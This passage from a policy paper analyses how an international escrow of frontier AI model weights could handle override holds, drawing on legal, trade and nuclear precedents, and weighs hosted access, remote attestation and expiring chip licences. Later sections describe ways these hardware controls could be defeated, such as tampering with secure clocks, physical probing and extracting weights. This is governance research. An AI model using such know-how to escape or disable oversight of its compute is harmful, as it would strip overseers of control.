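Under a capped hold, 10 votes might delay the release for 90 days. The panel could renew the hold for another 90 days with 12 votes and for a final 90 with 14. The weights would be released no later than 28 September 2030, 270 days after the original date.

South Africa's constitution limits states of emergency by requiring a larger majority for later extensions. According to the text on Acts Online, a declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and each later one needs 60%. A 60% majority can keep extending an emergency, whereas the escrow's hold would end even if every member wanted to continue it.

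The parties could build the capped hold from four copies of the key, each locked to a different date. They would split each of the first three between the time lock and the panel, and put the last behind the time lock alone.

| Date | Votes needed to keep the weights locked | Signatures needed to release them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 April 2030 | 12 | 4 |
| 30 June 2030 | 14 | 2 |
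| 28 September 2030 | no longer possible | 0 |

This version needs no public record of stop orders. A member's silence counts as a vote to hold, but even if every member lost every share, the recipients would still get the weights in September, provided the network that runs the time lock is still running then.

The panel must not be able to change the schedule. *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chip rules under which different updates need different approvers, and an update might change how later ones are approved. That flexibility may suit chips, but a panel that could rewrite its own time limit would in effect have a permanent veto.

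With the cap, the recipients know that bad-faith use of the veto could extend their wait from 1,096 days to at most 1,366. If a year's delay reduces the benefit of the model by a fifth, as in the earlier calculation, 270 days would reduce it by about 15%, while an open-ended veto could eliminate it.

However, requiring a larger majority for each renewal also ends justified holds. If the model really is dangerous and members stick to their first judgement, 94% of panels reach the ten votes needed for the initial hold, but only 65% have the 12 needed for the first renewal and 17% have the 14 needed for the second. The schedule works much better if evidence gathered while the weights are locked raises each member's chance of recognising the danger to 95%. More than 99% of panels then have 12 votes, and 83% have 14. Even then, two members who always favour release can prevent the second renewal,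 and four can prevent the first.

If the danger is real and nobody has found a remedy by 28 September, the dilemma returns. Another 90 days might be enough to repair the power grids or train a better safeguard, but the recipients would have no more reason than before to believe the next extension would be the last.

Poland's government faced a deadline of this kind in 2021, during a state of emergency on the border with Belarus. The constitution allowed 30 days and a single renewal of 60. Notes from Poland (2021) reports that shortly before the deadline, parliament gave the interior minister similar powers under the ordinary border law, and the ministry said it would immediately extend the restrictions for three months. Parliament had rejected an amendment that would have ended the new powers after three months, and one opposition politician called the law a way to "circumvent" the constitutional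 limit. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, records that in December 2025 the government again extended a border ban under the same law, this time one that began in June 2024.

An incumbent could do something similar if the escrow's cap were only a written rule. It could ask its own courts or parliament to forbid the custodians from handing over the key, and cite a new law instead of the expired hold. A time lock on the last copy would make release much harder to block, but this would apply to dangerous models as well as safe ones.

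## Who may invoke the override, and on what grounds

A cap on the length of holds limits how long misuse can last, but the treaty must still settle who can start a hold and what they have to show first. Panel members who work for the laboratory, a government or a safety institute would bring their employer's knowledge and interests with them.

### Seven possible holders

| Who might stop the release | What it knows about the model | What it gains from delay | How fast it can act | Whom it answers to |
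|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory (the depositor) | The most, since it runs the model every day | A longer commercial lead | Hours | Its owners and its government |
| The laboratory's home government | A good deal, through its own testers, its spies and its power over the laboratory | A longer strategic lead | Hours or days | Its voters and courts, if they are free |
| The recipients | Little until they hold the weights | Usually nothing, though one may want to keep the model from another | Days or weeks, if they must agree | Their own citizens |
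| A group of national AI safety institutes | Much about models made at home, less about foreign ones | Little, but their governments may gain | Days if they already have the model, months if not | The governments that fund them |
| An international agency | Whatever its inspectors may see | Little, apart from avoiding blame for a disaster | Days | Its member states |
| A court | Whatever the parties show it | Nothing | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a judgment | The law and any higher court |
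| Any single treaty member | Anything from a lot to nothing | Depends on its rivalries | Hours | Nobody else in the treaty |

The laboratory and its government know the most about the model, and they also gain the most from keeping it locked. Barring them from starting a hold would prevent them from starting one in bad faith, but a laboratory engineer is the person most likely to find a danger in December 2029. The treaty can ease this conflict by requiring the laboratory to report any danger it finds, with the evidence, and having someone else decide whether to stop the release. This works only if the people deciding can check the evidence in the time left.

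If any single treaty member could invoke the override, nobody could suppress a warning, but one hostile or careless government could stop a safe release. If the treaty had 40 members and each had an independent 2% chance of misusing the power, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of them did.

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could serve as a compromise. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because these tests need security clearance and deep access to the model. In the example, if ten institutes shared the decision, nine might therefore have to accept the results of the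 incumbent's own national institute for those tests. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree in 2027 that several foreign institutes could examine the weights.

### Stopping powers in current AI treaty proposals

Two proposals for AI treaties give a standing body the power to stop AI development. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published one of them, a draft agreement, in November 2025. Under it, a technical body monitors training runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. If the body sees worrisome capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause "until it deems it safe" to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome" or limit how long a pause may last.

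The United States and China, the first members of the council above this body, can each veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries must also approve each of these runs in writing before it starts. China could therefore keep an American run from starting, but the United States could veto an order to pause it once it was under way. If an escrow copied the draft and required written approval for release, either power could block the release alone. If release instead went ahead unless the technical body stopped it, either power could defeat the stop.

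The draft also lets the technical body's director change certain limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. An escrow could usefully adopt a similar rule, with the director able to order a hold that lapses after 30 days unless the panel confirms it.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which no state has a veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. If the members cannot reach consensus on the director's emergency changes within 24 hours, they vote. Under Article IV of this draft, a training run counts as approved if the agency has not responded after 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes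 by giving notice that it needs more time. The only remedy is an appeal. An incumbent with influence over the agency could use such a rule to delay a release indefinitely without anyone having to find a danger.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty under which safety institutes judge the risk of models above a certain size. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. If they determine that it is not, the states must ensure that development pauses. The proposal does not cover the case in which an institute is unconvinced that a model is safe but has not determined that it is dangerous.

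The burden of proof determines whether such a gap should count for or against the model. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and recommends tests convincing enough to do so, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Their rule makes sense for a developer that wants to go ahead, but in an escrow the laboratory may want somebody to stop the release. If the release depended on the laboratory proving its own model safe, the laboratory could block it by producing a poor argument or none. The burden should therefore fall on whoever wants the delay.

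### Software escrow: an objection freezes the deposit

Companies have used software escrow for decades. A customer that depends on a supplier's program asks the supplier to deposit the source code with an escrow agent. Source code is the human-readable version of a program, which programmers need to repair it. The customer typically gets the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

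EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow* describes the usual procedure for releasing escrowed code. The customer tells the agent that the release condition has occurred, and the agent notifies the supplier. The supplier then has a fixed time, such as two weeks, to object. The agent releases the code if the supplier doesn't object, and otherwise keeps it while the two sides go to arbitration.

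How much the supplier has to show depends on the contract. One clause in Law Insider, an online library of contracts, gives the supplier ten business days to state in writing that the release condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem. The supplier does not have to provide evidence. Another clause requires the supplier to follow its objection within ten days with information that "establishes" that no release condition has occurred. Neither clause requires the agent to judge the facts. Under a third clause, the agent holds the deposit until it receives joint instructions, the result of the dispute procedure or a court order.

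An AI escrow could borrow the rule that silence leads to release, which forces a party that wants delay to act openly and in time. But the supplier in these contracts can gain a long delay merely by objecting, because the deposit stays locked until the dispute ends. If the laboratory objected on 31 December 2029 and arbitration took 18 months, the recipients would wait until the middle of 2031 even if they won, much longer than the 270 days that the capped hold allows. A treaty that copied the procedure would need to set a deadline for the arbitrators and specify what happens if they miss it.

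### Letters of credit: payment unless there is fraud

Objecting is much harder in trade finance. Under an irrevocable letter of credit, a buyer's bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as a receipt from a shipping company. The bank checks only the documents, and the usual international rules give it five banking days to do so. A buyer who thinks the goods are defective cannot stop the payment and has to sue the seller afterwards.

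Courts recognise one main exception, for fraud, which a New York court made famous in *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* in 1941. A buyer had ordered bristles from a seller in India, and alleged that the seller had filled 50 crates with cow hair and rubbish and then presented shipping documents for bristles. The court refused to dismiss the buyer's suit to stop payment. Under the commercial code that American states have since adopted, a court can stop payment for forgery or material fraud if the buyer is more likely than not to prove it. The court must also ensure that the parties the order would harm are adequately protected against loss, which may require the buyer to post a bond.

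Judges have kept the exception narrow. In *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1982), the credit required shipment by 15 December 1976. The ship loaded the goods on 16 December, but a shipping broker's employee put the earlier date on the documents. The sellers did not know the date was false, and the House of Lords held that the bank still had to pay.

A government can block a payment or release that a court has refused to stop. In August 1979, after the revolution in Iran, a federal court in New York refused to stop a bank from paying about $30 million to an Iranian bank under a letter of credit, because the American company that had arranged the letter had not shown that it was likely to prove fraud. Three months later the US government froze Iranian assets, and its regulations let American companies put money due under such letters into blocked accounts. Similarly, a court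 that applied a narrow test to the override would give recipients little protection against an incumbent government that changed its law.

Courts can favour payment because a buyer can sue to get the money back, but treaty members could not recover a dangerous model's weights by suing the recipients. Fraud also concerns what the seller has already done, which a court can establish from evidence, whereas a model's danger depends on what may happen later. The fraud exception's bias towards payment therefore doesn't suit an escrow, but its use of security does. A laboratory that wanted to stop the release could be required to post a bond, which would go to the recipients if its objection failed.

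### The fuel bank: criteria fixed in advance

The closest existing parallel to an AI escrow may be the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan kept by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Many states buy enriched uranium for their power stations from foreign suppliers, and some fear being cut off for political reasons. They could build their own enrichment plants, but such plants can also make material for bombs. The IAEA therefore lets states buy from its reserve as a last resort. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about one full load for a typical large reactor.

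The IAEA's Director General decides whether a state may receive the uranium, using criteria that the agency's Board of Governors fixed in advance. According to the IAEA, the state must have lost its supply because of exceptional circumstances and be unable to get uranium any other way. It must have an agreement that opens its nuclear activities to inspection. In its latest report, the agency must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material in that state, and the Board must have no open issue about inspections there. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors.

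These criteria concern the recipient's need and conduct. They don't cover the danger of the uranium itself, because physicists already know what people can do with it. An official could apply similar criteria in an escrow to decide whether a treaty member had kept its promise of restraint, but would need another way to judge how dangerous the model is.

Even fixed criteria leave room for politics, because a state fails them if the IAEA Board is merely considering an issue about it. Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that the Board's 35 members could reject a false accusation by majority vote, though he accepts that states such as Iran may not regard the IAEA as neutral. An escrow with this rule would need a deadline for settling accusations, or an incumbent could keep an accusation open until the release date had passed.

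Two other IAEA arrangements bear on what an incumbent's government could be made to promise. Russia owns a separate reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium, but the Director General decides whether to release it and then, according to the IAEA, asks Russia to deliver it to St Petersburg. Under a British proposal that the Board approved in 2011, a supplier state promises to grant export licences to a recipient once the Director General certifies that the recipient has met its obligations. The IAEA's model agreement rules out demands beyond the supplier's international obligations and its published licensing standards. Harvey points out that a supplier could still break its promise and no court could punish it, but it would then be hard to deny that its reasons were political.

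The treaty in the example would need a promise of this kind. Without one, the laboratory's government could bypass the override by using its export laws to stop the laboratory or a custodian from handing anything over, much as it used an order to suspend Fable 5.

The bank has no record to judge it by, because nobody had requested uranium from it since it began operating in 2019, according to the plant that hosts it, as reported in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The market may work well, the bank may reassure states merely by existing, or states may not expect it to help. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reported that John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, generally supported the idea. But when the Board approved the bank, he said nobody had explained why governments that had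 refused fuel to a law-abiding state would then supply it through the IAEA. The uranium is now in Kazakhstan, which partly answers his doubt. Keeping weights outside the incumbent's territory would answer the same doubt about an escrow.

### Snapback: one objector can start the process

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a single participant start "snapback", a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Once a participant reported a serious breach, the Council's president had to put a resolution to continue the sanctions relief to a vote within 30 days (UN News, 2025).

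The wording of the vote determined who could benefit from a veto. Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions on Iran, but the vote was on keeping sanctions relief, so a veto could only help to bring the sanctions back. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the mechanism was meant to work this way.

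The United States first tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's other 14 members objected, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant, and the Council's president took no action. The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that Britain, France and Germany made the next attempt on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, while nine voted against. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin, the United Nations reported. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

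Russia and China did not accept the result. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the objection that the three countries had bypassed the deal's 35-day procedure for settling disputes. (The three had begun it in January 2020, but it never concluded.) RFE/RL (2025), an American-funded broadcaster, quoted Russia's deputy ambassador telling the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, reported that analysts expected the two countries might resist reviving the committee and expert panel that oversee the sanctions.

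A disputed stop order would do more damage in an escrow than in a sanctions regime. Sanctions still hurt if only half the world applies them, but a hold on weights fails completely if enough custodians believe it is invalid and hand over their shares of the key. The treaty should name one body that can rule quickly on whether an order is valid. It should also specify whether a member that has left or broken the treaty can still object.

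In 2025 the three countries acted 51 days before 18 October, when the Council's resolution was due to expire, along with their power to restore sanctions. People whose power is about to lapse have a reason to use it while they can, even if the evidence is still unclear. Panel members would feel the same pressure in the last days of December 2029, which is an argument for letting them order a short hold with a low burden of proof.

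The escrow could let one panel member pause the release of the weights without letting anyone veto its resumption. The pause would end after 30 days unless the panel voted to extend it. A bad-faith objection would then delay the release by a month, provided that members could not take turns objecting. If the incumbent could veto resumption, however, one objection would be enough to keep the weights locked permanently.

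### What an objector would have to show

| | Software escrow | Letter of credit | IAEA fuel bank | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The supplier denies that the release condition has occurred | Fraud or forgery | The state fails a criterion | A participant reports a serious breach |
| **Standard of proof** | A bare statement or supporting information, depending on the contract | In American law, fraud is more likely than not | The Director General finds that a criterion is not met | The participant's own belief |
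| **Burden of proof** | The supplier, if the contract requires information | The party that wants to stop payment | The state asking for uranium | Supporters of relief must win the vote |
| **Time limit** | About two weeks to object, often none for the dispute | Five banking days for the bank's check | None in the criteria | 30 days |
| **Review** | Arbitrators or a court | A higher court | The Board follows each request | None in the resolution |
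| **Reasons** | Sent to the customer, if the contract requires them | In a court's judgment | Reported to the Board | In the notice to the Council |

The grounds for an override could be limited to what people have learned since the deposit. The laboratory would have to disclose every danger it knew of in January 2027, and nobody could later cite one of these to stop the release unless new evidence showed that it was worse than previously thought. An incumbent could not then sign the treaty planning to use a known danger as an excuse to stop the release. It would also have a reason to be frank at the start, when the other parties could still refuse the model.

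The standard of proof should be far lower than in a fraud case. On the earlier figures (a benefit of 10 against a harm of 200), release stops being worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 4.8%. A court that required danger to be more likely than not would release a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, for an average loss of 74. If a one-year hold reduces the benefit by a fifth and gives people time to remove the danger, it is worth ordering once the chance of danger exceeds about 1%.

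But no test can reliably distinguish a 1% danger from a 0.1% one, so a standard this low would justify almost any hold. The parties could accept weak evidence for a hold of a few weeks and require stronger evidence for each extension. Like the rising majorities, though, this would eventually allow the release of a capability whose danger is real but hard to demonstrate.

Published reasons help outsiders judge whether a hold was honest, but the order to suspend Fable 5 had none. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a better rule, though for a different emergency, in which a state sabotages or attacks an AI project that it believes is breaking the agreement. Immediately or "as soon as security permits", the state must publish its purpose, what it has targeted and the conditions under which it will stop. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. This review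 is weaker than it looks, because the council acts only by consensus and the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Stating in advance what would end a hold would be especially useful in an escrow, because the recipients could work towards it and an incumbent would find it harder to invent new objections.

### What stopping a release should cost

An incumbent that controls the best evidence may be able to satisfy any of these rules with a plausible alarm. The treaty could instead let it stop the release but impose a penalty for doing so. Susanne Lohmann studied this idea in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government gives control of inflation to a central banker who is stricter than it is, so that the public will believe its promises, but it can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Without a penalty, the government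 would overrule the banker whenever that was convenient, but if it could never do so, the banker might do too little in a severe slump. Lohmann found that the best penalty is more than zero but not prohibitive. The banker then acts independently in normal times and gives way just enough in extreme ones to avoid being overruled.

An escrow panel might do the same, ordering a hold itself when it saw that the incumbent was willing to pay for one. A priced override could therefore affect decisions even if nobody used it.

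Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments sign trade agreements without knowing how hard their own industries will later press them for protection. An escape clause lets a government temporarily break the rules if it accepts an agreed penalty, often by compensating its partners. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too heavy, a government under strong pressure may abandon the agreement. With the right penalty, governments use the clause only in serious cases, accept the penalty, and return to cooperating.

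In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments willingly pay to use an escape clause because they want their partners to keep cooperating. The incumbent in an escrow has no such reason to pay by 2030, so the treaty would have to collect the payment in 2027, for example as a bond held outside the incumbent's territory.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the bond should be. Suppose that a year's delay is worth 2 to the incumbent, that a dangerous release would harm it by 50, and that a hold would prevent this harm. If the incumbent puts the chance of danger at q, a hold is worth 2 + 50q to it, so it will pay a price of c only if q is greater than (c − 2)/50. It will order a hold at a price of 2.5 if it thinks the chance of danger is above 1%, and at a price of 7 if it thinks the chance is above 10%. The price therefore works like a standard of proof without requiring anyone to judge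 the evidence.

The weakness is that the drafters must guess what delay will be worth to the incumbent. If a year's delay turned out to be worth 8, a price of 7 would not deter the incumbent from ordering a hold on a model it knew to be safe. A price of 20 would guard against this, but an incumbent that gained only 2 from the delay would then order a hold only if it thought the chance of danger was above 36%.

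A refund helps somewhat. Suppose the incumbent gets its money back if a later review finds the model dangerous, and the review correctly identifies 80% of dangerous models but wrongly finds 10% of safe ones dangerous. With a price of 20, an incumbent that gained 2 from delay would invoke the override when it thought the probability of danger was at least 25%, instead of 36% without the refund. It would still pay 18 on average to stop a model it knew to be safe. But the refund also gives the incumbent a reason to influence the review.

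A restriction on the incumbent laboratory, in place of a monetary payment, could adjust automatically to its gain from delay. The simplest version would bar the laboratory from using the model, or any more capable one, while the recipients waited. Delay would then not extend the laboratory's lead over the recipients, though the laboratory might still lose ground to rivals outside the treaty. The rule would be unfair to an honest laboratory if the danger came from criminals getting the weights rather than from the model's behaviour when held securely. Inspectors would also need to check what the laboratory's chips were running.

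Freeing the recipients from their own limits during a hold would be easier to enforce, since they could simply start training. The incumbent would also lose the restraint it had bargained for. But if the hold was justified, several states would start racing to build a model similar to one just found to be dangerous. A safer penalty would be to pledge chips in a third country at the start and transfer a share of them to the recipients for each 90 days of delay, with limits on what they could train.

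The parties must also decide who pays when someone other than the incumbent requests a hold. A safety institute gains nothing from delay, so even a small fee might deter it from making a request. If the institute paid nothing and the incumbent paid only for holds it requested itself, the incumbent would look for a friendly institute to make the request. Charging the incumbent for every hold would remove that loophole, but an incumbent that found a danger in December 2029 would then have a reason to hide it. Waiving the charge for dangers the incumbent reported itself would encourage honesty, but it would also let a dishonest incumbent delay release for free.

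## Releasing only what can be taken back

The overrides so far all have to work before the weights are released, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The fourth answer to the dilemma removes that deadline by never giving the recipients a copy they control. On 1 January 2030 they might instead get access to a model hosted on somebody else's machines, weights that stay locked inside secured hardware, or chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission. If a researcher finds a danger in March, the host can still add a safeguard or end access, so the panel has much less to decide the previous December.

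On the earlier figures (a benefit of 10 against a harm of 200), handing over weights is worthwhile only up to about a 4.8% chance of danger. Suppose hosting reduces the benefit to 8, because recipients can't adapt the model freely, but lets the host end access after a tenth of the harm has occurred. Hosted release is then worthwhile up to about a 29% chance of danger. This holds only if the host notices the danger before most of the harm is done, so it would not apply to an attack that was over in an afternoon.

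### Central hosting or a national operator

Belfield compares two ways of sharing a model within a proposed partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies. With central hosting, users in every member state would send requests to one site, which would make theft and misuse less likely. With national operators, the partnership would transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. Each operator could adapt the model to local needs and run it on nearby machines, which would respond faster.

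For an escrow, the main difference between central hosting and national operation is who can switch the model off. A central host can cut off a country within minutes, but a national operator that has the weights can keep running the model after losing its licence if its own government protects it. Belfield expects the US government to make the partnership's main decisions, while allies could raise concerns or leave. But an ally that left would presumably lose access to a centrally hosted model, so the right to leave would give it little protection.

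Belfield likens the operators to nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant and are subject to inspection. Inspectors would similarly monitor the operators for copying and for further training that gave the model dangerous abilities. The comparison understates the difficulty, because copying the weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice.

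### What remote attestation proves

Secured hardware could put the weights in the recipient's country without letting the operator read them. It relies on remote attestation, a way for a distant party to check what a machine is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current chips. An escrow could use it as follows:

1. The recipient installs servers that run in a confidential mode. Their hardware encrypts everything in memory with keys that the operator's own software never has.
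2. When a server starts, its hardware makes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The depositor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software both sides have approved. Only then does it send the key to the weights.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The approved software answers requests but has no command for exporting the weights.

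Attestation proves that a genuine chip started up with particular software, but not that the software is free of flaws, that the model is safe, or that nobody has attached a probe to the circuit board. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and explicitly excludes physical attacks.

The recipient has to trust the hardware too. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the chips that control another bloc's machines, it could hide a flaw in the chips and use it to restrict the machines. They consider one remedy, which is to fit two controllers, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could shut the device down by making its own controller disagree.

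### A permission that runs out

Once a server has the key to the weights, the depositor needs a way to end the server's use of them. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. A stop command would not work because the device's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the command.

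In the mechanism Petrie and Aarne describe, an authority signs a licence that is valid for a limited time and specifies the oldest software version the device may run. The device checks the signature, its software version and a secure clock. If the licence has expired or the software is too old, the device stops or, in some designs, runs only a restricted set of computations. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the device never has to go online.

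The clock is a likely target for attack. If the device only counted its own operations, an owner could leave it idle and save up running time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that a clock set to the actual time would also stop people from stockpiling licences and using them all at once. But researchers would still need to work out how to stop an owner from slowing the clock, for example by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

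The parties must also choose how long each licence lasts. With a three-month licence, a recipient could keep using a model for up to three months after the panel found it dangerous, and for about six weeks on average. A weekly licence would cut the average to three or four days, but it would give the signatories 52 chances a year to refuse renewal instead of four.

### Whoever signs can refuse

An expiring licence ends access if the signatories do nothing, whereas under the stop-order design the release went ahead if the panel did nothing. A signatory whose consent is essential can therefore demand concessions every three months. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state bypasses the controls on its own chips and then disables its rivals' machines by refusing to sign for anyone else.

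The remedy mentioned earlier is to let some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the current permission. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose five states sign each quarterly licence. Each has an independent 2% chance per quarter of refusing for selfish reasons, and each recognises a real danger 80% of the time.

| Signatures needed to renew | Chance of at least one selfish shutdown in three years | Chance that a real danger stops the next renewal |
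|---|---|---|
| All five | 70% | nearly 100% |
| Any three | about 0.1% | 94% |
| Any one | practically zero | 33% |

Renewal by majority looks far better than the alternatives, but in a crisis several signatories would likely refuse for selfish reasons at the same time, so the 0.1% figure is probably too optimistic. Majority renewal also works less well in a small group, because with only three signatories, any two can withhold renewal to extract concessions from the third.

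Renewal by a single signature also means that one signatory could agree to stricter rules with all the others, then secretly extend the old permission for its own data centres. In an escrow, a recipient that was also a signatory could renew its own access forever. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

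### An override that never lapses

Recipients can fairly object that revocable access is not what they wanted from an escrow. Under the capped hold, they would have the weights by 28 September 2030 and could then use them without anyone's permission. Under revocable access, they would never gain that independence. The override would apply after the release instead of before it, and it would never expire. It would also become more powerful, because by 2032 the recipients' hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on the model. The incumbent could then win more concessions by threatening to switch the model off than it could have won in 2029 by threatening to delay the release.

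*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which develops open AI search systems, defines sovereignty over AI as the ability to build and run it without an outside provider's continued cooperation. Hosted access does not meet that definition, however generous the terms. Caribou's *The off switch problem* argues that the risk of losing access now divides rich and poor countries, as cost and infrastructure do, because a country can pay for a model, build it into a live service, train its staff and still lose it. After the Fable 5 suspension, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

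Similar reasoning appeals to incumbents. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that the US government should be able to run frontier AI outside the constraints of the large cloud companies. The paper also observes that the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic would not arise if the government controlled the weights.

Recipients and outsiders would disagree about when to release the weights, because recipients suffer only part of the harm. With these numbers, if all the harm is counted, hosted access is better than an unconditional release of weights once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.1%. If the recipients suffer only a quarter of the harm, as in an earlier example, they should prefer the weights until that chance exceeds about 4.3%, even if they trust the host completely.

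The weights would not make them independent either, because they would still need replacement chips and the model would age. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules cover even some chipmaking equipment produced abroad. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that if the frontier matters as much as it seems to and the United States is as volatile as it seems, anything short of competing at the frontier is "sovereignty theatre". Leicht has disputed those premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing. Caribou considers the urge to own everything "largely a trap". Even so, if the incumbent turned hostile, a state with its own copy would lose only future models and chips, while a state with hosted access could lose the current model the same day.

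### Making access harder to withdraw

The parties could make renewal the default, so that the incumbent could not end access by staying silent. But they cannot build that default into the recipient's chips, because the recipient could block any stop order. Someone the recipient does not control would have to issue each renewal unless the panel objected, and that person or body could refuse.

Issuing licences in advance would greatly weaken the threat of a sudden cut-off. If recipients always held four dated quarterly licences, they would have between nine months and a year to prepare. But they could also keep running a dangerous model for that long. A shorter supply, perhaps four weekly licences, would give hospitals time to switch to another system without letting a dangerous model run for most of a year.

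Using several independent hosts would also help. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running, so all of those states would have to act together to disable anybody's chips. If each of three hosts had a 10% chance of cutting off the recipients for selfish reasons in a given year, the chance that all three did so would be 0.1%. But all three would also have to recognise a real danger, and if each had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all three did would be only 51%. Each host also adds a place from which the weights could be stolen. And the hosts are independent only if no single government can give orders to all of them or to the company that supplies them. Fortune reported that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and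 Britain. A group like that might supply hosts outside the incumbent's reach.

Hosting a model on the recipient's soil keeps the incumbent from seizing the machines and, if the hardware is secured, from reading the recipient's requests, but the licence can still expire. Aarne and Petrie describe a variant without that weakness, in which a state shares a model to other states' secure devices and the sharing "could not be retracted". The devices would still protect the weights and enforce the safeguards. Recipients would gain lasting use of the model, but nobody could stop them from using it if a danger turned up that the safeguards did not cover.

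A guaranteed minimum would limit what the recipients could lose. The permanent right to small computations, mentioned earlier, would not be enough to run a frontier model for a whole country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore adds that authorities could sign particular workloads as permanently safe, such as running a named model with named safeguards. It also warns that people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its first use. Petrie and Aarne think the level is hard to set, because a generous minimum leaves little to control and a tiny one guarantees very little.

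Limiting how much recipients can use the escrowed model would not make a guaranteed minimum of access safe. A tenth of the model's normal capacity might keep a tenth of the hospitals running, but it could easily be enough to design a weapon. Guaranteeing access only to an older, well-studied model would be safer. Recipients can provide part of that guarantee themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to store open-weight models on domestic machines, keep enough computing capacity to run them, and regularly practise switching critical services to them.

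Finally, the recipients could hold something that the incumbent needs. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that countries trade specialised strengths for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The Netherlands could probably do this because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, but most treaty members have nothing comparable. Aarne and Petrie consider a more general form of leverage, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licences. An incumbent that cut off the recipients would then risk having its own chips disabled. This is probably the best answer to the recipients' complaint, but the incumbent would have to accept the same dependence that the recipients resent, and one quarrel could shut down AI services on both sides.

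### When the weights escape

All these arrangements fail if someone extracts the weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking limits on AI development would take many compromised chips, but extracting a model may take only one. They propose detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching an attacker who had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, but only a 0.1% chance of catching one who had slipped in a single device.

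Hosting on the recipients' territory makes this worse, because it gives a government unlimited time alone with the machine. Designers can add sensors that erase the keys or destroy the chip when someone opens the case. But Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, cites two 2026 papers on attacks that insert hardware into a server's memory connections, one of which has a title describing the method as low-cost.

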